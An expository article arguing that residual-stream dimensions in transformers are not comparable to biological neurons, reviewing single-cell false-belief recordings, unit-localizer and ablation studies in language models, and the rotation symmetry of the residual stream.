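# Why a transformer dimension is not a neuron: privileged bases, superposition and the selection of responsive units

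## What is being compared: cells, hidden states and axes

In *Single-neuronal predictions of others’ beliefs in humans* (2021), Jamali, Grannan and colleagues found that some cells in the human prefrontal cortex fire at different rates depending on whether a person is considering someone else's true or false belief. In *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models* (2023), Jamali, Williams and Cai reported that some single numbers inside large language models, the programs that produce text by predicting the next word, also differ between true and false beliefs. They called these numbers artificial neurons.

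The second study deliberately copies the method of the first. Both present short stories, take one value per unit (the single element being tested) on each trial, and test whether that value differs between the two kinds of story. Whether the results are comparable depends on what a unit is in each study. The first study's units are cells, which are living bodies enclosed by membranes, while the second's are numbers in a model's hidden state, which are coordinates and so depend on a choice of axes.

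### The false-belief task

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people think, and the false-belief task is its classic test. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published an early version for young children in 1983. In one of the stories that Jamali and colleagues played to their participants in 2021, you and Tom see a jar on a table, Tom leaves, and you move the jar to a cupboard. The participants were then asked where Tom thinks the jar is.

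The right answer is the table, and anyone who tracks only the jar will get it wrong. The matching true-belief trial has nearly the same story, except that after Tom leaves, you open the jar without moving it. The question is worded identically, but Tom's belief is now true. A correct answer here is weak evidence of theory of mind, because a person who ignores Tom and reports where the jar is will also give it.

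The human study added a control story in which a photograph, rather than a belief, goes out of date. You and Tom take a picture of the jar on the table, you move the jar, and the question is where the jar is in the picture. The jar's past and present locations differ in this story too, but answering doesn't require thinking about Tom's mind.

The stories for language models follow the same plan. Charles leaves his wallet on a shop counter and later comes back. In one version the wallet falls on the floor while he is away, and in the other nobody touches it. Both versions end with the same question about where he will look. Jamali and colleagues also matched the number of words within each pair, and they took numbers from the model only at the words of the question. The wording of the question therefore cannot explain a difference in those numbers between the two versions. The wording of the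 stories still could, since one story must include an event that the other does not.

### What an electrode records

A nerve cell receives signals from other cells at junctions called synapses, and these signals raise or lower the voltage across its membrane. If the voltage passes a threshold, the cell fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike along its output fibre to other cells. The usual measure of a cell's activity is its firing rate in spikes per second. This rate cannot fall below zero, and it was low in the belief recordings. Jamali and colleagues measured averages of about 1.5 spikes per second in one group of 32 cells, or roughly three spikes in the two seconds that a question took.

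Researchers identify a cell in such a recording from its electrical spikes, without seeing the cell itself. The participants were awake patients undergoing surgery for deep brain stimulation, a treatment for conditions such as tremor and Parkinson's disease. The team advanced five tungsten microelectrodes through the cortex in steps of 10 to 100 micrometres until they picked up steady spikes. An electrode tip lies outside the cells and often picks up more than one of them, so the researchers sorted the spikes by shape. They kept a cluster of spikes only if it was clearly distinct from the background noise, had the waveform of a cortical cell, and kept that waveform throughout. At least 99% of its spikes also had to be two milliseconds or more apart, because a single cell can't fire again immediately after a spike.

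The team called the results "putative neurons", a reasonable caution because sorting can assign a spike to the wrong cell. Even then, a particular cell fired the spike. Each cell has its own membrane, threshold and synapses, whatever notation the researcher uses. A researcher can compute 0.6 times the rate of one cell plus 0.8 times the rate of another, and that sum may separate the two kinds of story better than either rate alone. A third cell might receive something like it as input. But neither of the two cells fires at that rate, and no electrode could isolate the sum as a separate cell.

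### One layer of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. Falcon-40B, one of the models in the belief study, has 60 layers and uses 8,192 numbers per token (Malartic, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024, *Falcon2-11B Technical Report*).

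The layers do not replace this vector. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in, so every token position carries a running total from the bottom of the model to the top. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream, while other authors call the same vectors embeddings or hidden states. A dimension is one coordinate of the stream, for instance number 4,017 of the 8,192. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer i is

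r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r(0) is the vector from the initial lookup, a(i) is the output of the layer's attention block and m(i) is the output of its feed-forward block, or MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). All of these have the same length, 8,192 in Falcon-40B. Otherwise one could not add them.

Attention is the only part of a layer that carries information from one position to another. When the model processes the question about Tom, only attention can bring in information from the sentence in which the jar moved. The attention block consists of parallel heads, 128 in Falcon-40B. Each head multiplies the stream vectors at the current and earlier positions by a matrix that reduces each vector to 64 numbers. It then mixes these short vectors across positions, using weights it computes from the stream, and multiplies the result by another matrix to get back to 8,192 numbers.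 The sum of all the heads' outputs is a(i).

The MLP works on one position at a time:

1. It multiplies the stream vector by an input matrix, which gives a longer list of numbers. The list is typically four times as long as the stream, so a stream of 8,192 would give 32,768.
2. It passes every number on the longer list separately through a nonlinear function. The simplest such function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The results are the MLP activations, and one of them is an MLP neuron.
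3. It multiplies the activations by an output matrix, which brings them back to the length of the stream. This is the MLP output m(i), which the layer adds to the running total.

Both blocks rescale the vector before they use it, a step called layer normalisation. The sum has the same form whether the two blocks read the stream in parallel, as in the Falcon models, or attention adds its output first and the MLP reads the updated total, as in many other transformers.

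A researcher who wants "the activity of the model" can therefore take different kinds of numbers from several places. An MLP neuron resembles a cell in some ways. Its incoming weights are one row of the input matrix, its outgoing weights are one column of the output matrix, and the nonlinear function acts on it alone, a little like a firing threshold. An entry of the MLP output is a weighted sum over all the MLP neurons in the layer. A dimension of the residual stream combines far more, because it adds one entry of the original token vector to contributions from every attention head and every MLP so far. It can be positive or negative and has no natural resting level.

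In a sense, dimension 4,017 has wiring too, because the stored matrices contain weights that write to it and others that read from it. But it has no nonlinear step of its own. Elhage and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream as a channel through which the layers communicate, with no processing in the stream itself.

The belief study took its numbers from this channel. Jamali and colleagues describe them as the output of each transformer module, plus the input to the first one. They loaded their models through the Hugging Face software library, whose documentation, *Model outputs*, defines hidden states in the same way, as the output of each layer plus the initial embeddings. The output of a whole layer is r(i), the total after both additions, and none of the values is an MLP neuron. The hidden states of Falcon-40B are 61 vectors of 8,192 numbers each, or 499,712 values per token.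 The study averaged each value over the tokens of the question and then tested it on its own, much as one would test the firing rate of a cell.

### Axes, rotations and privileged bases

A basis is the set of axes used to write a vector as a list of numbers. A model's native basis is the one its stored weights use.

Imagine a residual stream with only two dimensions. Suppose that its average over false-belief trials is (4, 6) and its average over true-belief trials is (1, 2). Both coordinates differ between the trial types, the first by 3 and the second by 4. Now turn the axes by about 53 degrees, so that the new first axis points along (0.6, 0.8) and the new second axis along (−0.8, 0.6). To get the new coordinates of the false-belief point, multiply entry by entry and add:

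0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2

−0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 6 = 0.4

The false-belief point is now (7.2, 0.4), and the same sums turn the true-belief point into (2.2, 0.4).

Neither point has moved. They are 5 apart in the old axes (the square root of 3² + 4²) and 5 apart in the new ones (7.2 − 2.2). Their distances from the origin and the angle between them are also unchanged. A change of axes that preserves all lengths, distances and angles is a rotation. The individual coordinates do change. Both dimensions respond to the trial type in the old axes, but only the first does in the new axes, where the second is 0.4 whatever Tom believes.

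A basis is privileged if the architecture or training makes its axes different from a random rotation of them. The nonlinear function in the MLP does this. In the native axes, ReLU turns the vector (3, −4) into (3, 0). In the rotated axes used earlier, the same vector is (−1.4, −4.8), and ReLU turns it into (0, 0). Because the result depends on the axes in which the function is applied, rotating the MLP activations would generally change what the model does. The residual stream has no such constraint, because every block reads from it and writes to it through matrices, and one could rotate the stream and those matrices together without changing what the model does.

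In their 2021 framework Elhage and colleagues sort the places in a layer accordingly.

| Where the numbers come from | Numbers per token | What one number is | Privileged by the architecture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 8,192 in Falcon-40B | A dimension: one coordinate of the running total | No |
| MLP activations | Typically four times the length of the stream | An MLP neuron | Yes |
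| MLP output | Same as the stream | One coordinate of what the MLP adds | No |

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) typically reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis. Their example of a privileged basis is the transformer MLP, and their example of a non-privileged one is the residual stream. By that usage, the artificial neurons of the belief study are not neurons. This usage does not settle whether a dimension can behave like a cell in the ways that interest neuroscientists. A privileged basis gives a model some incentive to align its features, the properties of the input that it represents, with the axes, but Elhage and colleagues stress that the features often fail to align.

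### Where the views part

There are three main views about which part of a model to compare with a cell. The belief study treats a single dimension as good enough, since it has a value on every trial and researchers can apply the same test to it as to a cell and look at the results. A second view is that residual-stream coordinates are arbitrary, so a finding about dimension 4,017 is partly a finding about the choice of coordinates. Other researchers look for the model's real units among sparse features, which are directions in the activation space. Only a few of these features are active at a time, and a model may have many more of them than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

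Part of this disagreement can be tested by experiment. The case for comparing individual cells with anything is stronger if brains use the axes that cells provide, and weaker if information in the cortex is spread across cells in arbitrary mixtures. A trained model may favor some axes even if its architecture treats them all alike. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that a few native coordinates take on values far too large for a randomly chosen basis, but this leaves open whether those coordinates have anything to do with beliefs. It is also unclear what a percentage of responsive units can show if rotating the axes can change it, as it did in the two-dimensional example. Anyone who would replace dimensions with sparse features or MLP neurons has to show that these do better on the same tests.

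## The case for comparing cells and dimensions one by one

Neuroscientists who record from single cells rarely know beforehand what those cells represent. Researchers can run the same test on each dimension of a model without first knowing what the model's features are. They can then remove the responsive units and see whether performance on the task gets worse, which is rarely possible in a human brain.

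### Cells that respond to another person's belief

In the main experiment of the human study, Jamali and colleagues recorded 212 cells in 11 participants. They targeted the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area near the midline of the frontal lobe that is active in brain scans when people think about what others believe. They did not screen the cells for a response to the task, so their percentages are based on all the cells they isolated.

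On each trial the team took a cell's firing rate over one second, starting 200 milliseconds into the question, and tried to predict the type of trial from that rate alone. For a single cell, this means finding a cut-off rate that separates false-belief trials from true-belief trials. The team set the cut-off using 80% of the trials, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this 200 times with different splits. They then did the same with shuffled trial labels to see how accurate the predictions would be by chance. A cell passed if its real accuracy had less than a 2.5% chance of arising that way.

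Of the 212 cells, 49 (23%) passed. Using these 49 together, the team could tell true-belief from false-belief trials 78% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The team had picked these cells because they responded, so the 78% describes the responsive cells and not the whole area.

A cell could pass this test without having anything to do with beliefs if it fired more whenever something in the story had changed. The photograph stories check for that. Of all 212 cells, 46 distinguished outdated photographs from accurate ones, and 11 of those were among the 49 belief cells. If the two kinds of response were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 49 × 46 / 212, or 10.6 cells, so belief cells were about as likely as other cells to make this distinction. The team also trained a classifier on the belief stories and applied it to the photograph stories, where it scored 50%.

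Another control tests whether the cells respond to the jar being moved, which happens only in the false-belief version. In about a fifth of the belief trials, Tom watches through the window as you move the jar, so only his knowledge differs from the false-belief version. The cells' activity distinguished these trials from the false-belief ones with 77% accuracy, almost the same as before. In four further patients, with 112 more cells, the team asked about the participants' own imagined beliefs, such as where they would expect to find the jar if it fell to the floor after they left the kitchen. For these questions, the activity of cells that had distinguished other people's true and false beliefs gave chance accuracy (49%).

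The cells' activity was also related to whether participants answered correctly. The team could decode whether the belief was true or false with 72% accuracy on trials that participants answered correctly, but with only 56% accuracy on an equal number of trials that they answered incorrectly. Average firing did not differ between right and wrong answers, which makes a general lapse of attention a less likely explanation. This is still a correlation, since nobody switched the cells off to see whether participants would then make mistakes.

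The exact location of the cells is less certain than it first seemed. When the team later reconstructed the recording sites on a standard brain model, the sites were further back, further to the side and more widely spread than it had reported. The team published a correction in 2023, which left the cell counts and decoding results unchanged. But most of the activity that brain scans link to theory of mind lies in front of the corrected sites, so the 49 cells probably come from near or outside the specialised regions. This means the 23% is not the share of responsive cells in the brain's theory-of-mind area. The correction matters little for a comparison with language models, which have no matching anatomy.

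### The same test on hidden states

In 2023 Jamali and colleagues tested open models from four families (Falcon, LLaMA, Pythia and GPT-2), with up to 40 billion parameters, on their stories. These models were weak by later standards. They averaged 52% on false-belief questions, barely better than guessing, and the best, a LLaMA variant with 33 billion parameters, reached 69%.

The team had 76 trials in matched pairs, which gives 38 of each type. They ran a Mann-Whitney U test on each dimension's average over the question, in every layer. The test puts all 76 values of one dimension in order from lowest to highest and adds up the positions, or ranks, of the false-belief trials. If that sum is R, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of false-belief and true-belief trials, then

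U = n₁n₂ + n₁(n₁ + 1)/2 − R

U is the number of pairs, each made up of one true-belief trial and one false-belief trial, in which the true-belief value is higher. There are 38 × 38 = 1,444 pairs, so U should be around 722 for a dimension whose values don't depend on trial type. The further U is from 722 in either direction, the stronger the evidence of a difference. The team counted a dimension as responsive if the difference was significant at the 0.05 level. Because the test uses only the order of the values, it works equally well for firing rates and for numbers that can be negative.

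In Falcon-40B, no dimension was responsive from the input up to layer 8. The share of responsive dimensions then rose to a peak of 6.3% in layer 25, or about 516 of 8,192. In a LLaMA variant with 30 billion parameters, the peak was 5.6%, in layer 19. The share in each model's best layer averaged 3.9% for models with at least 12 billion parameters and 0.6% for models with 7 billion or fewer. These figures are hard to interpret on their own, since a 0.05 threshold would pass about 5% of dimensions by chance and rotating the axes could change the count.

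As a control, the team shuffled the words of each story and left the question intact. The share of responsive dimensions fell significantly in the large models and did not change significantly in the small ones, so the presence of certain words does not by itself explain the result. But shuffling removes everything that word order conveys, including whether the wallet fell at all, so the control cannot separate a response to Charles's belief from a response to the falling wallet. Some story pairs separate these better. In one, the wind blows an apple off a tree in both versions, and the difference is whether Ned sees it. However, the model study had no counterpart to the photograph stories, which the human study relied heavily on.

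The team also decoded the trial type from all the dimensions of a layer at once, using logistic regression, a standard classifier based on a weighted sum of the dimensions. They trained it on 75% of the trials and tested it on the rest, keeping both members of each story pair in the same set. Accuracy reached 81% for Falcon-40B and averaged 75% in the large models and 67% in the small ones. With shuffled stories it dropped to 55%. In the small models, fewer than 1% of the dimensions passed the single-unit test, yet the layer as a whole still carried a fair amount of information about the trial type, so counting units one at a time can miss information that a layer carries.

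Jamali and colleagues called the resemblance to the human cells "striking". They pointed out that the share of responsive dimensions rises with the model's size and its accuracy on false-belief questions. They also noted that these dimensions sit in neighbouring middle and upper layers, much as theory of mind in the brain depends on high-level regions and hardly at all on the visual areas that receive input. They acknowledged that the percentages are far below the 23% found in the human study.

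Of these parallels, the link with model size is a real finding that the wording of the stories can't easily explain, since the wording was the same for every model. The position of the layers is weaker evidence. The question is worded identically in both versions, so the activations on those words can't differ until attention has brought in information from the story. We should therefore expect little difference in the early layers for any fact in the story, whether or not it concerns a belief.

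The evidence linking the responsive dimensions to correct answers is also weaker than in the human study, which compared trials that participants had answered correctly and incorrectly. For Falcon-40B, the team compared trials that their own classifier had sorted correctly and incorrectly. The responsive dimensions differed more between true and false beliefs in the correctly sorted trials (0.60 against 0.25 standard units). But the classifier uses those same dimensions, so some such difference is almost certain to appear, and it does not show that the model uses them to answer.

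### Testing without a theory of features

Testing units one by one requires fewer initial decisions than other ways of reading a hidden state. Finding a belief direction requires training a classifier on labelled examples, and finding sparse features requires training a large dictionary of them. The single-unit test needs only two sets of trials and the activations that the model already produces. Researchers can also choose units in one experiment and test the same units in another. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) give this as an advantage when comparing many models.

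The argument also does not require each unit to stand for one thing. Many of the cells that Jamali and colleagues recorded in 2021 carried information about the physical facts of the story, yet nobody concludes that cells are the wrong thing to record. A dimension that responds to several unrelated things may likewise carry more information about one of them than a random mixture of dimensions would. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this in language models, where native dimensions matched linguistic properties and human brain responses slightly but consistently better than rotated ones did.

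A unit's response is still only a correlation, in a model as in a brain, but researchers can intervene more easily in a model. They can ablate a unit, which means replacing its value with zero or another uninformative number, and run the same task again. If ablating the responsive units hurts performance more than ablating an equal number of random ones, the model was using something those units carry.

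### Finding language units and removing them

The later unit-level studies use a tool from brain imaging called the functional localizer. People's brains differ in layout, so neuroscientists often define a region by what it does rather than where it is. To find one person's language network, they measure brain activity while the person reads sentences and while the person reads lists of made-up words, then select the places where the two measurements differ most.

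AlKhamissi and colleagues gave the same kind of material to language models: 240 sentences of 12 words each, and 240 strings of 12 made-up words. Their units are residual-stream dimensions, taken from the output of every layer. A Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions per layer therefore has 131,072 of them. For each unit they compared the size of its activation in the two conditions with Welch's t-test:

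t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations within each condition, so t is large when the averages are far apart compared with the scatter around them. The team kept the units with the highest t across the whole model. In the language experiments, they took activations only at the last token of each string.

They then ablated between 0.125% and 1% of the units in ten models and compared the damage with that from ablating the same number of units chosen at random from the rest. In the Llama model, 0.125% is only about 164 dimensions. Even this smallest ablation lowered scores on three language benchmarks, with an average effect of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Falcon-7B normally writes that it jumps over the lazy dog, and it still did so after losing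 a random 1% of its units. After losing the top 1% of its language units, it produced disconnected word fragments.

The units also behaved like the human language network in some respects. They responded most strongly to ordinary sentences, less to scrambled words or grammatical nonsense sentences, and weakly to arithmetic and computer code. Small sets of language units generally predicted activity in human brain scans better than small sets of random units.

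The ablations show that these dimensions matter a great deal, but are less informative about whether they matter for language in particular. People with damage to their language areas can often still do arithmetic or reason about other minds. A language model, by contrast, receives every task as text, and AlKhamissi and colleagues note that without its language units it can no longer do anything that depends on understanding the input.

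*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* is a more specific study, focused on grammar. In it, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) also worked with dimensions of the residual stream, in seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They used 1,000 sentence pairs, one sentence grammatical and the other not, for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they took the absolute value of every dimension at the last token and kept the 1% of dimensions where grammatical sentences raised this value most.

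To test whether the selection was stable, the team split each phenomenon's sentence pairs in half and selected units from each half. The two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their members, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1% expected by chance. When the team randomly labeled sentences that were all grammatical as "grammatical" or "ungrammatical", the overlap fell to 1.03%. This rules out the explanation that the method just picks the same few dimensions with unusually large values each time. However, a steady difference between two kinds of sentence would show up on the same axes each time in any fixed basis, so the overlap does not show that the native axes are special.

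The selected units partly matched textbook categories of grammar. The units for different kinds of agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject ("the keys are") or a determiner to its noun ("these keys"), overlapped by 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and other phenomena. The pattern was similar in Russian and Chinese. Other textbook categories did not form such groups. Phenomena involving quantifiers, for instance, shared hardly any units with one another.

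Setting the top 1% of units to zero lowered accuracy on unseen sentence pairs by an average of 7.61 percentage points, against 1.68 for random units. The drop for the top units ranged from 20.91 points in Gemma to 0.76 in DeepSeek. The gap between selected and random units also depends on the ablation method. Kryvosheieva and colleagues report in their appendices that zeroing the top 5% lowered accuracy by 15.17 points, against 12.72 for a random 5%. Replacing the top 1% with an average activation instead of zero lowered it by 7.88 points, against 5.82 for random units. Random ablations can therefore do nearly as much harm as targeted ones, and a comparison at a single setting can make the selected units look more special than they are. The team also lists its reliance on the native basis as a limitation, because grammatical information could lie in directions that do not line up with any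 dimension.

### Belief units under ablation

The ablation argument is much weaker for beliefs. Jamali and colleagues did not ablate the responsive dimensions in their 2023 study. AlKhamissi and colleagues tried something similar with a theory-of-mind localizer from brain imaging, which compares ten false-belief stories with ten stories about outdated photographs, maps or signs. The same contrast served as a control for the human cells. Ten stories of each kind are enough to find the relevant regions in a person's brain.

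In four of the ten models, ablating the top 1% of theory-of-mind units did more harm than ablating random units. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, showed a clear difference, while Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct showed none. The language localizer, by contrast, had worked in all ten of the models tested with it.

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with two of the same researchers, found still less. The team applied the same localizer to 11 language models of up to 72 billion parameters, again using the outputs of whole layers. They set to zero the 1% of units that responded most to false-belief stories, the 1% that responded least, or a random 1%, and tested the models on three sets of false-belief questions. Removing the most responsive units did not hurt performance significantly more than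 either alternative. The team also used a localizer for demanding thought in general, which compares hard sums with easy ones. On all three sets, removing the units it selected lowered accuracy more than removing the theory-of-mind units did.

Jamaa and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that ten stories of each kind may be too few to pick out the right units in a model, even if they are enough for a brain. The other is that the output of a layer may be the wrong place to look. The first would leave the case for dimensions intact, but the test would need better stories. The second would be evidence against using dimensions as the unit to compare with a cell.

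### Stronger results from a different unit

The clearest causal results come from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). Human brains have largely separate networks for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about the physical world, and social reasoning, and the team asked whether language models do too. They studied six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks across these four domains. Their units were MLP neurons, not dimensions of the residual stream.

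They selected units by their estimated effect on the answer and not by their response alone. Each problem has a near-twin with a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each MLP neuron, a method called attribution patching computes

score = (activation on the original − activation on the twin) × gradient

where the gradient measures how much the model's preference for the right answer changes with a small change in that neuron. Suppose a neuron has the value 2.0 on the original and 0.5 on the twin, and the gradient is 0.1. Its score is 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which estimates how much of the preference for the right answer would be lost if the neuron took its value from the twin. A neuron that responds strongly but has no influence on the answer scores zero, although it would pass a test of responsiveness with ease.

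The team selected the top 0.1% of MLP neurons for each task. Tasks within a domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. The team then carried out the replacement, giving the top neurons for one task their values from the twin problem and measuring accuracy on every other task.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
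|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, so the groups might reflect only that. Han and colleagues therefore ran the analysis on GPT-2, an old model that handles the words but cannot solve the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated language from everything else, but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the finer divisions depend on the model being able to do the tasks.

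Of the four within-domain effects, only the social one bears on beliefs, and it is the smallest. Just two of the nine social tasks are about beliefs and goals; the others concern emotions, relationships and social norms. The original comparison was attractive partly because cells and dimensions underwent the same test. Attribution patching loses this advantage, because it needs the gradient of the answer with respect to every unit, and nobody can measure that for a cell in a patient's cortex.

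## The case that residual-stream coordinates are arbitrary

All of these language-model studies tested dimensions in the model's native basis, except Han and colleagues, who used MLP neurons. The mathematical objection is that, for any standard transformer, one can build a second model that gives the same output for every text but has different coordinates in its residual stream. A dimension that responds to false beliefs in one model may have no counterpart in the other. Since both models compute the same function, that function gives no reason to prefer either set of dimensions.

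### Rotating a model without changing its output

The construction relies on the fact that every block reads from the stream and writes to it through matrices. Leaving normalisation aside for now, one can write any block as

F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x)

where x is the stream vector, W_in is the matrix that reads it, σ is the block's nonlinear operation and W_out is the matrix that writes the result. The notation and the short derivation come from Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*. Let Q be a rotation matrix. Its transpose Qᵀ, the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, undoes the rotation, so QᵀQx = x for every vector x. To rotate the whole model:

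1. Replace every initial token vector x with Qx.
2. Replace every reading matrix W_in with W_in Qᵀ. The block then computes W_in QᵀQx = W_in x, the same numbers as before.
3. Leave σ alone. Its input has not changed, so its output has not changed either.
4. Replace every writing matrix W_out with QW_out, so that the block adds QF(x) to the stream instead of F(x).
5. The new total is Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x)), which is the old total rotated. The next block therefore receives a rotated stream, and steps 2 to 4 apply to it in the same way.
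6. After the last layer, multiply the matrix that turns the stream into scores for the next token by Qᵀ, as in step 2. The scores are the same as in the original model.

In the two-dimensional example from earlier, the rotation turned the average for false-belief trials from (4, 6) into (7.2, 0.4). Suppose an MLP neuron has incoming weights (1, 2). Before the rotation, its input is 1 × 4 + 2 × 6 = 16. Step 2 turns the weights into (2.2, 0.4), so the input after the rotation is 2.2 × 7.2 + 0.4 × 0.4, which is also 16.

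Attention works the same way. Each head reads the stream through three matrices, two that determine which earlier tokens it draws on and one that determines what it copies from them. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) applies the rotation to all three. *ARO* (2026) points out that the rotation has to be the same for the token vectors, every layer and the final output matrix, because they all read from or write to the same stream.

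Rotating the stream preserves the model's function only if the weights are rotated to compensate. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) includes a numerical check in which the compensated model matched the original to about 14 decimal places, while rotating the stream without adjusting the weights changed the function. The argument holds however nonlinear σ is, because the rotation cancels before σ acts. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* warns that later layers don't respond linearly to a change in the stream, even though they read from it and write to it with matrices.

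### Normalisation

The normalisation before each block needs more care. The simpler of the two common methods, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. In a version with a single learned scale α,

RMSNorm(x) = α · x / √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

where d is the number of dimensions. The denominator depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves, so it makes no difference whether one rotates or normalises first. Dividing (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), and the earlier rotation turns this into (1, 0). Rotating first gives (5, 0), and dividing by 5 gives (1, 0) again. A change of axes that stretches some directions more than others would alter lengths and fail this test, as *DOTResize* (2025) notes. The symmetry of a normalised transformer is therefore narrower than "any invertible change of axes", but it includes every rotation.

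Most real models multiply each dimension by its own learned gain instead of using a single scale, and this step depends on the axes. With gains of 2 and 1, the normalised vector (0.6, 0.8) becomes (1.2, 0.8), and the rotation that takes (3, 4) to (5, 0) then turns it into (1.36, −0.48). Rotating first and then applying the gains gives (2, 0). LayerNorm, the other common normalisation method, also subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry. Rotation changes this average as well, from 3.5 for (3, 4) to 2.5 for (5, 0).

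Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, showed how to move both operations into neighbouring weights:

- **Gains.** Multiplying dimension 7 by its gain and then applying W_in gives the same result as multiplying column 7 of W_in by that gain beforehand. One can therefore build the gains into the reading matrices and drop them from the normalisation.
- **Mean subtraction.** Subtracting the average is itself a matrix multiplication. One can apply that matrix to the initial token vectors and to everything the blocks write, so that the running total always averages zero and the normalisation has nothing left to subtract.

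The converted model has plain RMSNorm, gives the same outputs as the original, and can be rotated freely. LayerNorm does leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) special, as Thrash and colleagues observe, because mean subtraction removes it from the input to every block. But this direction makes the same angle with every axis, so it doesn't favor any dimension over another. The argument therefore covers all four model families in the 2023 belief study: LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm, and Falcon, Pythia and GPT-2, which use LayerNorm.

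### Rotated models in practice

The algebra is exact, but computers round numbers, which could in principle make the native axes matter. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this on a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions. They trained it with the single-scale form of RMSNorm, which did not affect its performance. They then generated random rotations and applied each one to all the matrices that read from or wrote to the stream. The model's test loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, was about 3.02 before rotation. The rotations raised it slightly on average, but by far less than the difference between two models trained from different random starting weights.

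Engineers now use the symmetry to reduce the memory and computation that models need. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the stream to concentrate its variation in as few axes as possible, then delete the axes with the least variation. Only the deletion changes what the model computes. They removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on standard tasks. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations to remove unusually large values, so the model can run on 4-bit numbers.

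Separate training runs also seem to produce different axes. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, compared two small models that differed only in their random seed. Even after he aligned the directions used to predict the next word, the directions that represented concepts in the models' middle layers were about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated directions would be. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained dictionaries of sparse features on one version of Pythia-70M and applied them to versions trained from other seeds. At every internal site, the dictionaries reconstructed the other model's activations less accurately than guessing the average would. A single fitted rotation brought the reconstructions nearly back to the quality the dictionaries achieved on their own model.

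McCann also found that the fitted rotations were almost exactly as far from "no rotation" as random ones would be. This is weak evidence that the axes were mixed, because randomly reordering the same 512 axes would give almost the same distance. Reordering alone would not harm a unit-by-unit comparison. Cells have no fixed order either, and no particular cell in one person has an exact counterpart in another. But a rotation can also mix dimensions, so that what one dimension carries in one model is spread across hundreds in another.

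Native axes may still be unusual in a trained model. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes a stream with no rotational preference before training and some unusual coordinates afterwards. The symmetry shows only that the architecture gives no reason to expect a dimension to be meaningful, so evidence that one is must come from trained models.

### Why MLP activations are different

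The construction does not work for MLP activations, as the earlier ReLU example showed. To cancel a rotation applied before ReLU, a matrix applied after it would have to restore the original output for every input, and no such matrix exists for a typical rotation.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of axes pass through various nonlinear functions. ReLU allows only reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number, since doubling a unit's input doubles its output. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function, allows only reordering. Because neither lets units mix, an MLP neuron keeps its identity in every equivalent version of the model, though its position in the list and sometimes its scale can change.

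The team tested this on small image classifiers. They transformed the input to one nonlinear layer, froze everything up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). Networks recovered much better from a random reordering and rescaling than from a random rotation, which the later layers couldn't undo.

In a second experiment, more directly about responsive units, Godfrey and colleagues counted how many units in larger image networks matched a nameable concept, before and after rotating the axes. In a standard ResNet-50, which applies ReLU to its running total, the share of interpretable units fell as the axes were rotated further from the native ones. It did not fall in two networks without a nonlinear function at that point. These are image models, and counting nameable concepts is a rough measure, but the results match the symmetry argument's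 prediction that native axes matter where a nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a related result about two networks whose values can be converted from one to the other by a linear map at each of two adjacent layers. If the task makes real use of every unit's nonlinearity, the units that feed the nonlinear function must match one to one, up to scale. For ReLU, this is because each unit has a kink where its input crosses zero, and if the two networks' kinks were in different places, no linear map could make the next layers agree. The proof does not apply to the residual stream, because no function there acts on the coordinates one at a time.

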